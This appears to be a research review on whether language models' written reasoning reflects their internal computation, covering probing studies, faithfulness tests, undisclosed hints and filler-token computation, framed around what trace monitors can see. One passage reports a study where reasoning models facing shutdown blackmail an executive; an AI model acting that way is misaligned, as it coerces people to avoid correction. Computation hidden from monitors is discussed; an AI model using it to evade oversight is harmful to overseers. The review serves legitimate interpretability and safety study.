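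Successful early stopping shows that the remaining text wasn't needed to produce the answer, but it doesn't mean the model was concealing anything. If a model writes "so it must be C" halfway through its reasoning and then checks its work, stopping there saves half the tokens, but a monitor would have read the answer in the text by the time the probe detected it.

### Sub-answers that appear as the model writes them

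The clearest evidence for late answers comes from arithmetic. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. Three worked examples taught the models to write out each step. The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for every position, layer and variable, and counted a value as available once a probe could read it with over 90% accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results depended on how many additions or subtractions the value required:

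| Operations needed | Best probe accuracy before the trace | Best accuracy during the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the problem states the value) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 36–51% | 100% |
| 2 | 17–23% | 100% |
| 3 | 18% | 100% |

The last column omits a variable that one type of problem included as a distraction. No probe decoded its value with more than 44% accuracy, so the model may not have computed it. Each value that the answer required first became readable in the equation where the model wrote it. For example, in one type of problem, probe accuracy for the value of B passed the threshold at token 16 of the trace, and the model wrote the value at token 17.

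A probe that succeeds one token before a number may only be detecting the next word, which is the problem Han and colleagues identified. The important result from Kudo and colleagues is the low accuracy at earlier positions. Their linear probes could have missed a value stored in a more complex form, just as Boppana and colleagues' linear probe missed answers that their attention probe found. But a miss is less likely here because Kudo and colleagues used a separate probe for each position in traces with identical layouts, while Boppana and colleagues used a single probe for all positions in traces of varying form.

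They also replaced blocks of hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B with states from another problem. This changed the final answer only when the block covered the answer's own equation or the most recent occurrence in the trace of a value that equation needed. They conclude that the trace faithfully reflects the computation. That holds for this format, but the worked examples required the model to write down every intermediate value, so the experiment can't show what the model would have computed early if it had been allowed to skip steps.

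*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives no good evidence that Olmo-3-7B uses carries computed before its written reasoning when it adds numbers with several digits. Linear probes could read the carries at the end of the prompt about as well as they could later, which might suggest that the model computes them early. But a column usually produces a carry when its two digits add up to ten or more, and a linear probe can do that comparison itself if the states encode the digits. Swapping in states from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. Blocking attention to written statements about carries affected the model's later predictions more than blocking attention to random passages did.

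### A short planning horizon

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one method to study both easy and step-by-step tasks. They trained a small network to predict the final answer from a hidden state, and tested it along the reasoning traces of Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same 12 tasks.

In one task, parity, the models had to say whether a digit occurred an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The table shows the average probability of the right prediction as the models finished counting.

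| Point in the trace | Qwen3-32B | Specially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits still to check | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| One digit still to check | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Last digit checked | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The models could see the whole sequence from the start, but their hidden states did not reveal the answer until the count was complete. Without a trace, Qwen3-32B did no better than chance on this task. In contrast, on commonsense questions and MMLU, predictions of the answer from the hidden states improved sharply within the first few tokens of the trace.

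Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a gist of the answer, not the result of a plan, because it was less accurate than the answers the same model gave when it had to respond without a trace. Another explanation for the lower accuracy is that the model doesn't finish working out the answer until it has to give one. At the start of a trace, its next token is a word such as "Okay", whereas a direct question makes it use all its layers to pick an option.

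The hidden states showed little sign of longer plans. The right token was among the five most likely predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for later ones. The hidden states also predicted the length of the reasoning trace poorly, except on tasks where it follows from the length of the input.

### Choices that the prompt leaves open

Many choices that matter for oversight are judgments, unlike arithmetic problems, which have one right answer. One example is Qwen3-8B's choice to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent could read this choice reliably only after the reasoning trace, except in a version of the model fine-tuned to decide immediately. They probed the reasoning version only before and after the trace, so the results don't show where in between the choice formed.

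A further result suggests that the model recognizes the situation before it makes the choice. Mendi and Bent trained another probe to identify what was missing from the conversation, such as a correction or a definition. The missing item was easiest to read before the trace and became harder to read by the end, while the choice became easier to read.

The original model also behaved differently without the trace. It spoke up at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned first. Cutting the trace short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. Compared with filler alone, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions modestly but reliably back towards the original ones.

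In a five-day project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz sampled ten traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for each of 92 invented criminal cases. In 18 cases the model reached "innocent" and "guilty" at least three times each, so the prompt clearly hadn't settled the verdict. They then inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence of a trace and compared the model's scores for the two verdicts.

In the main example from JeaniceK and colleagues, police find 47 grams of cocaine in the defendant's apartment, and the defendant says it is for personal use. The score moved sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and the paraphernalia, then back to neutral after one about the defendant's explanation. The researchers say that models often change their answers late, sometimes in the final sentences, but they give only this one case and no overall rate, so the study doesn't establish how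 common late changes are. The swings may also be partly local, since a verdict forced right after a damaging sentence will tend to reflect that sentence.

### Two questions from the first token to the last

Boppana and colleagues tested R1 on a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. Before R1 has written anything, the probe gives option B a probability of over 90%. R1 then writes that it needs to recall the term and works through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence doesn't change. R1 finally writes "B", so the written reasoning doesn't seem to have changed its answer.

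For comparison, the table uses a sum in the format that Kudo and colleagues used: "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + D, D = 2 + 3; A = ?". It has four steps, one more than their longest chains.

| Text | What a probe could probably read |
|---|---|
| The question | D about half the time, the other values hardly at all |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + D, D = 2 + 3 | No change, because the model is copying the equations |
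| D = 5 | D, just before the model writes "5" |
| C = 1 + D, C = 1 + 5, C = 6 | C, just before "6" |
| B = 2 + C, B = 2 + 6, B = 8 | B, just before "8" |
| A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 8, A = 9 | A, just before "9" |

The final answer becomes decodable about one token before the model writes it. But the models solve these problems almost without error, so the question already determines the answer, as in Han and colleagues' puzzles.

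### Why the timing differs

The number of dependent steps in a problem fits these patterns better than difficulty, the usual explanation. Each step in a parity problem is trivial, but the answer settles only at the very end. Humanity's Last Exam is extremely difficult, but the answer often never changes, because the model can't improve on its first guess. Answers to recall questions settle early because the model can look them up in a single pass. GPQA-Diamond falls in between because its questions require both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

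Model size seems to matter mainly for recall. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues could read the answer with a probe early in the full R1's trace, but in smaller models trained to imitate R1, the probe improved mostly late in the trace. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size among their models. In the arithmetic problems, a one-step value was readable before the trace 50% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 67% in the 32-billion-parameter version. For two-step values, the rate was about 18% in both models.

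Scalena and colleagues argue that model family affects where the answer settles more than difficulty does. But they excluded every question the model answered correctly without a trace. This removed the easy recall questions, where answers settle earliest, so they couldn't measure the full effect of difficulty. They also measured the boundary as a share of the trace. If two models reach an answer after 200 tokens, and one stops at 400 while the other keeps checking until 1,000, their boundaries fall at 50% and 20%. Some of the difference between Gemma and GPT-OSS may therefore reflect how much each writes after reaching its answer.

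On GPQA-Diamond, the conclusion depends on the measure. R1's performativity is almost zero, which suggests that its reasoning is genuine. Datta and colleagues found that 46% of the tokens on the same test came after the last change of answer, and Scalena and colleagues found long stretches of text after the boundary. The studies used different models, but their findings could all be true of a single trace. Performativity measures whether the text lags behind the hidden states, while the other two measures show how much the model writes after its answer stops changing. A model that works out an answer, states it openly and then writes a thousand more tokens checking it would have low performativity and a lot of redundant text.

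## What tests of faithful reasoning measure when computation happens early

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. To test it, researchers usually change the written reasoning or the question before it, without directly altering the hidden states, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, they usually conclude that the model wasn't using its reasoning. But an answer can stay the same for several reasons, and these tests don't show where the model computed it.

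### Four ways to damage a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed four tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and later studies still use versions of them. The team gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

The truncation test is an early form of forced answering. Lanham and colleagues made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, plotted how often that answer matched the final one against the share of the trace seen so far, and measured the area over the curve. The area would be zero if the model gave its final answer from the start, and 0.3 if the match rate rose in a straight line from 40% to 100%.

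In the mistakes test, another model rewrote one sentence of the original model's reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct answer, 7.2%.

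| Task | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
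| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues read a small area as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is fixed. On the three science datasets, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA.

However, scores on easy tasks are weak evidence of how the model used its trace. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace, so the two answers had to agree on at least 92% of questions. They would agree that often even if the trace completely determined one of them. A large area can also mislead. On LogiQA, traces often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

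The same problem affects the finding on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a trace, and agreement fell as the problems got harder. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often reason less faithfully. But a model that can add 264 and 964 without a trace will answer 1,228 either way, even if it follows every written step when it has them. The test therefore measures how much a model needs its trace, which can differ from how much the model uses it.

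The paraphrase test checks whether the wording of the trace encodes hidden information. A model that wasn't given the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the original model then finished it. Accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks, which suggests that the exact wording held no hidden information. This result is informative for AQuA, where the trace raises accuracy by 15 points, but not for ARC Easy, where accuracy would have stayed the same even if the trace had contained nothing useful.

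The filler test checks whether a trace helps only because its extra tokens give the model more computation. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task and fell slightly on some. They infer that the extra positions alone don't let the model do useful hidden computation. Some later models do gain from filler tokens, however. The test can't rule out hidden computation over the question itself, which happens before the model reaches the dots.

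### Precomputed or recomputed

If a model gives the same answer after researchers delete its whole reasoning trace, the truncation test does not show whether the model *precomputed* the answer or *recomputed* it. The hidden states over the question may already have contained the answer. Or the model may have computed it again from the question when it reached the answer prompt, which can happen whenever researchers force an answer.

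An answer could have shaped the trace only if the model computed it beforehand. If "B" was in the KV cache before the first sentence, the model may have written the trace to argue for it. If the model worked out "B" only when the researchers made it answer, the trace may have been real reasoning that reached a result the model could also get another way.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeats the arithmetic experiment by Kudo and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-7B must find one value to calculate another. Before the model wrote its trace, a linear probe decoded the first value correctly 64% of the time and the final answer 32% of the time. When the model had to answer without a trace, it was right on 69% of similar problems. The gap between 32% and 69% suggests that the model often finishes the calculation after reading the question. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two prompts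 differ and the linear probe may have missed some answers.

Reasoning models pose the same problem on a larger scale. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that, when given only the first quarter of their traces, these models still solved nearly half of the problems they had solved with the full traces, and it concludes that the essential information accumulates early. That result alone doesn't show how much of the success came from the retained quarter and how much the models could have worked out from the question.

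Attention weights don't show whether the question's positions hold a finished answer or only the information needed to compute one. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that, on average, 71% of attention at the final answer token went to the question and 29% to the reasoning trace. But the model would have to attend to the question's positions in either case.

### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

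Hint tests change the question instead of the trace. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used worked examples that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its traces gave other reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran hint tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases in those tests and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Its own tests of 12 open models found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

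A trace is usually judged unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which the prompt can affect the answer, one through the trace and one direct. Both are possible in a transformer because the keys and values computed over a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is B" remain in the cache. The final position can attend to them directly, and so can every position in between, where they can influence which fact the model recalls or whether it checks its work. The hint can therefore change the answer by either route without the trace mentioning the professor.

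Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately, using traces that didn't mention the hint. If p(question, trace) is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

indirect effect = average of p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

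where the hinted trace is one that the model wrote after seeing the hint. In three small chat models, the professor's opinion had a clear indirect effect on every task, often about as large as the direct one. A hint in the prompt's metadata worked mostly by the direct route. Black squares marking the answer worked mostly through the trace.

An indirect effect shows that the text affects the answer, but the effect may come from a single line. If the hinted trace says "so the answer is B", that line could raise the probability of B even if the argument before it had no effect.

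The filler test and the hint test also gave conflicting results. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced traces that had omitted the hint with three dots, more than 20% of answers changed in many settings, and up to 60% in one. They also applied a test by Tutek and colleagues, which trains a model to forget one reasoning step and then has it answer without a trace. If the answer changes, the model was relying on the content of that step internally. At least half of the traces they could test from Llama-3.2-3B contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. A trace can therefore describe a computation accurately even if the model doesn't need the written version.

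Zaman and Srivastava argue that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. To support this, they sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces with the hinted answer would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% at k = 16. But a 13% chance of disclosure per trace is enough to produce that figure, and a monitor that reads only one trace still misses the hint most of the time.

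In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how an undisclosed hint affects a model's reasoning. They chose 40 MMLU questions on which the hint, a professor's opinion, made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that trace, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

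As Macar and colleagues included more of a hinted trace, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. They had removed the hint and every hidden state computed over it, so the hint could influence the answer only through the text. They call this "nudged reasoning". Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. The experiment selected questions on which the model's answer varied, so it provides less evidence about cases where a hint determines the answer from the start.

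### What an edit does to the model

A mistake inserted into the trace conflicts with what the model can compute from the question. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University studied how GPT-OSS-20B handles this conflict when adding three-digit numbers (*Schrödinger's CoT*, 2026). They used 256 traces with a fixed wording, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. So the sum is 546." They changed one number, for example the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result became 641.

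When Kang and colleagues edited numbers in the model's written reasoning, the next number followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average across five steps. When they changed the last sum, the model copied the new number after "So the sum is" only about half the time. They infer that in the other half the model had determined the answer independently of the trace. But "541 + 5" was still in the text, so the model could have redone that addition.

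A further check supports this more modest reading. Changing only the first 511 altered the next result in 9.4% of cases, changing only the second did so in 21.1%, and changing both did so every time. The model followed its written numbers when they agreed but otherwise usually relied on something else.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the edit itself changed the model's attention. They recorded attention patterns from unedited traces of other sums and forced the model to use them on the edited traces. The next number then followed the edit in 73.3% of cases, compared with 21.1% under the model's normal attention. With patterns recorded from other edited traces, the rate was 14.7%, so freezing the attention wasn't enough to produce the effect. The model apparently relies on this number in ordinary traces but attends less to it when it looks wrong. Most other steps showed the pattern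 less clearly, and the model may be able to do simple addition without a trace.

They also let the model continue freely after an edit and classified 60 of the results by hand:

- In 44, the model pointed out the error and corrected it.
- In 8, it carried the error forward but then stated the correct sum anyway.
- In 6, it added an unnecessary step that brought the calculation back to the correct sum.
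- In 2, it followed the error to a wrong answer.

Under the mistakes test, 58 of these 60 would count as evidence of post-hoc reasoning because they end in the original answer. But a careful reasoner would also correct mistakes openly. Kang and colleagues add that a visible correction could be a rationalization if the model detected the error only because it already had the final sum.

### Regenerating text instead of editing it

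Resampling avoids inserting text that the model wouldn't have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces had 144 sentences on average. To measure the effect of sentence S, they kept everything before it and let the model write a new sentence and finish, 100 times. They discarded continuations in which the new sentence, T, meant much the same as S, and compared the remaining answers with those from 100 continuations that kept S:

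importance(S) = D[ answers when T replaces S, answers when S stays ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same.

The model wrote both versions, and a random draw decided between them, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment on the model's own behaviour. Neither version contains a sentence from outside that the model could detect and repair. The comparison also includes the effects of later steps, whereas forced answering misses the contribution of a sentence that starts a calculation the model hasn't yet carried out.

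In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal. Resampling showed that the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply at that sentence. Forced answering did not show this rise, because the model had proposed the calculation but not yet done it.

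The two methods also rank types of sentence differently. Calculations had the largest effect when measured by forced answering. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations, because the model would usually do the same calculation once it had the plan. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Bogdan and Macar add that people reading the trace often fail to pick out the most important sentences.

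A sentence with no measured importance may still be necessary. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 128 continuations from each of several successive points in a trace and measured how often the model reached the right answer. They note that a long multiplication may leave this rate unchanged because the model can always reproduce the calculation, even though it still has to carry it out.

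Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the start of a stronger model's trace. With as little as 20% of it, the weaker models could solve problems they had previously failed. One model can't read another's cache, so the help must have come through the text.

Macar and colleagues compared resampling with editing. In their scenario, a model acting as a company's assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds emails about an executive's affair. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning hardly changed how often four reasoning models resorted to blackmail. The models' own sentences with the same meanings had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail altogether. A null result from an edited trace may therefore mean only that the model ignored the inserted text.

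Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, even when they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. This is evidence that stating the motive doesn't drive the blackmail, but the motive itself still might, because the hidden states over the emails remain and may affect the decision without any such sentence.

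### Copying the last number

An answer that clearly depends on the text of the written reasoning may still not depend on its argument. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) gave three small models edited versions of their own correct solutions to school maths problems, then had them write the final answer. The table shows how often they answered correctly. The samples differ slightly between rows.

| What the model sees before it answers | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
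|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct steps, wrong number in place of the answer | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| Wrong numbers in the steps, correct answer left in | 100% | 99% | 58% |
| Original trace | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The models mostly copied the number at the end of the trace. Corrupting the earlier numbers made almost no difference if the answer remained, and correct steps didn't help if a wrong number replaced it. Yet Qwen could often finish the calculation when there was no number to copy. A truncation test would correctly show that Qwen depends on the end of its trace, but that dependence comes largely from copying.

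The wording of an appended answer also affects how often models copy it. When Liu appended a wrong number as "the answer is X", Qwen and Llama copied it almost 90% of the time. When the number appeared alone, Qwen copied it 45% of the time and Llama 26%. Liu also found that when the models wrote freely, their answers matched the last number in the trace in 96 to 97% of cases. This match is weak evidence of copying, since a model that reasons properly would also end its trace with its answer.

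None of this shows that the steps were useless when the model wrote them, and Liu doesn't claim they were. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested both how models write their steps and how they read a finished trace, using one task. Accuracy was 1.5% from the question alone, and fewer than 5% of the final correct answers were already correct after the first step. The models needed their steps to produce the answer, but when reading a finished trace they relied on its stated conclusion. Corrupting the steps of a finished trace therefore tests how the model reads them, which may differ from how it reasoned when writing them.

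Other tests also found less copying. In Liu's tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied a wrong final number only 9.5% of the time. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) removed sentences that declared the answer and found little or no loss of accuracy. When it replaced the answer's keywords with those of a wrong option, the model chose that option only 6 to 8% of the time.

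### Telling the explanations apart

| Test | Result | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cut or delete the trace | Same answer | Precomputed over the question; recomputed at the answer position; the remaining text was enough |
| Insert a mistake | Same answer | The model ignored the trace; it noticed the mistake and repaired it |
| Reword the trace | Same accuracy | The meaning matters and the phrasing doesn't; the trace wasn't needed |
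| Replace the trace with dots | No gain in accuracy | No useful hidden computation; hidden computation over the question only |
| Add a hint | New answer, hint not mentioned | The hint acted directly on the answer; it nudged the reasoning |
| Regenerate a sentence | Same distribution of answers | The sentence is irrelevant; the model reliably produces an equivalent later |
| Change the last number | Answer follows it | The model copies regardless of the steps; it treats the number as the result of its reasoning |

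A probe combined with attention blocking could distinguish a precomputed answer from a recomputed one. A probe at the end of the prompt, like the one Cox and colleagues built, shows whether the answer can be decoded there, and blocking attention can show which earlier positions the answer position uses. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) blocked attention in models that reason in vectors instead of words. It stopped the answer position from attending to a chosen set of earlier positions, which cut accuracy to 3.8%, then restored access to them one at a time.

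In an ordinary model, researchers could delete the trace and let the answer position read only the last token of the question. They would have to apply the same restriction to the rest of the added phrase, which could otherwise pass information along. If the probe finds the answer at that last token and the model still gives it, the answer was probably precomputed. If the probe finds nothing and the model succeeds only when it can read the earlier words of the question, the answer was probably recomputed. Researchers need the probe as well as the restriction because the last token might hold information that the answer position still has to combine. A precomputed answer could also be spread over several positions, so they would need to let the answer position read different sets of positions before ruling out precomputation.

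## Extra computation over meaningless tokens

When Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with rows of dots in 2023, their model's accuracy didn't rise. But many later models answer better when meaningless text comes between the question and the answer. The text is the same for every question, so it can't supply any part of the answer.

### What a dot adds

Each dot after a question adds one column of hidden states to the grid. Every state in that column can use the states one layer down for the question and the earlier dots, so 100 dots give the model 100 more positions where it can work on the question in parallel. Without the dots, the answer position has to finish the computation using only what the columns over the question stored in the cache. Attention can't reach later tokens, so the column over the third word of a question can't use the rest of the question, but every dot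 can use all of it.

Unlike written reasoning, filler dots don't lengthen the chain of serial steps behind an answer. A dot fixed in advance carries no information from the top layer back to the bottom one, so the serial computation is still limited to the model's L layers. A reader on Redwood Research's blog asked whether unlimited filler that the model chose to write could allow many steps of serial thinking. In a standard transformer, it could do so only if the model's choices, such as when to stop, passed information forward, and a fixed row of dots leaves the model no such choices.

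On this account, filler should help when parts of a problem can be worked on in parallel, but only if it comes after the question. Brauer and colleagues confirmed the point about placement in large open models, where the same filler raised accuracy on their tasks when it came after the question but not when it came before.

### A task built to need dots

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can use filler tokens to solve problems it otherwise fails. In the main task, 3SUM, the model is given a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is "true" because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second.

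With six dots, the model can give each dot one pair.

| Dot | Pair | Sum | String needed to reach zero | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| 3 | A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| 4 | B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

One layer computes all the sums, the next searches for the missing strings, and the answer position then checks whether the search succeeded at any dot. A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs and 220 triples, so the procedure needs more dots than it would for a shorter list, but the same number of layers.

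Pfau and colleagues trained a Llama-type model with 4 layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. On lists of six, the model learned the task with or without filler tokens. On lists of 12, only the versions with filler or a trace succeeded, even though the version with neither trained for five times as many steps.

| Task | With a trace | With filler | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
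| 3SUM, 12 strings | 100% | 100% | 66% (near chance) |
| 2SUM-Transform | 95.1% | 93.6% | 78.7% |

In 2SUM-Transform, the model counts pairs that add up to zero. A code shifts all the digits, and only the last token of the question identifies the code, so the model can't do useful work when it first reads the strings. The filler here repeats the question, which lets the model go over the strings again once it has the code. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%.

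To check that the model was using the dots, the researchers froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with each additional batch of dots and reached 98% when 60% of the dots were available. On an easier version of the task that needs no filler, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score, so the retrained layer wasn't solving the task by itself.

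Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. The successful ones were trained on an even mix of filler examples and written traces that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. Each sum is independent of the others, so a model can compute them in parallel over the dots instead. Models trained on filler alone stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, the same as with no filler. Pfau and colleagues also tried traces that adapt to the problem, checking the second digit of a triple only if the first digits had already added up to zero. In eight of nine training runs with these traces, the models learned nothing they could transfer to filler. Human reasoning usually adapts in this way, so ordinary text seemed poorly suited to teaching models to use filler. The researchers expected large models to use filler only if their training text contained enough parallel reasoning. They also expected adding whole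 numbers to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler.

### Padding and the class TC0

Complexity theory gives an exact limit on what filler tokens can add. The limit concerns circuits of simple gates arranged in layers. Each gate can read any number of earlier outputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or a threshold, which checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are on. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits with the same number of layers for every input length n can solve it, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n.

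Some tasks that people do one step at a time are in TC0, including parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. A person would go through the string digit by digit, but threshold gates can test every possible count at once, and one more layer can check whether the true count is odd. By contrast, most theorists believe that deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is not in TC0.

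A fixed transformer that reads n tokens and answers at once can solve only problems in TC0, under realistic assumptions about its numerical precision. Pfau and colleagues point out that adding filler tokens doesn't change this. If a circuit with p(n) gates can imitate the transformer on n tokens, where p is a polynomial, then adding nᵏ dots requires p(n + nᵏ) gates, which is still polynomial in n, and the number of layers stays the same. A long enough written trace does take a transformer beyond TC0.

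Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved the converse, that a transformer of fixed depth with enough padding can solve every problem in TC0. Their proof treats a problem as a logical formula and gives each padding token one combination of values for the formula's variables. The formula for 3SUM begins "there exist i, j and k", so a list of 12 strings needs 12³ = 1,728 tokens, which is more than the pair method above needs. They also studied looping, which repeats a block of layers more times for longer inputs and so adds depth, whereas padding adds width. A padded transformer that loops a number of times proportional to log n can solve the network problem.

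*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that transformers with fixed, low numerical precision can solve only some of the problems in AC0, a smaller class that lacks threshold gates, but can solve all of them when given pause tokens. In the proof, each token stands for a gate or wire in a circuit, and two transformer layers reproduce one layer of the circuit. The cleanest result assumes that the weights can be chosen freely for each input length, and the result for more realistic models is weaker. London and Kanade also trained two-layer models on parity, which the models learned with pause tokens and apparently couldn't learn without them.

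These proofs make different simplifying assumptions, and results about transformers often change with them. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that results about padded transformers are unusually stable. Numerical precision and depth determine what the model can compute, while the type of attention and the width of the hidden states barely matter, as long as each position has enough bits to identify it uniquely.

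The theorems describe what some choice of weights could do as inputs grow without limit. They don't show whether 300 dots will help a particular model with a particular sum, or whether training will produce the right weights. For example, Qwen3-32B was at chance on parity without a reasoning trace, even though parity is in TC0.

### From no benefit to a benefit

Models trained to use blank tokens benefited from them before ordinary models could. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues pretrained a model with up to 50 "pause" tokens before each answer. London and Kanade report that this improved its scores on commonsense questions and school maths. Introducing the tokens only in fine-tuning gave mixed results. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) extends the idea by training models on a trace of abstract tokens with no meaning in human language. If the model chooses each abstract token, its choice feeds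 back into the bottom layer, so the trace can add serial depth as well as width.

Models without this training seemed to gain nothing. Pfau and colleagues cite 2023 tests by Sachan, in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler tokens. GPT-4 was a partial exception that year. It gained about 10 percentage points on one set of school maths problems but little or nothing on three other tasks.

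Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, repeated the experiment with newer models. One test set contained 907 mostly easy competition problems, many for middle-school students, and the other contained generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The prompt included ten solved examples, and the model had to give the numerical answer immediately. In the filler condition, the text "Filler: 1 2 3 …" followed the problem. In another, the problem appeared several times.

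| Model | Competition: problem once | Counting to 300 | Problem 5 times | Arithmetic: problem once | Counting to 100 | Problem 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
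| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

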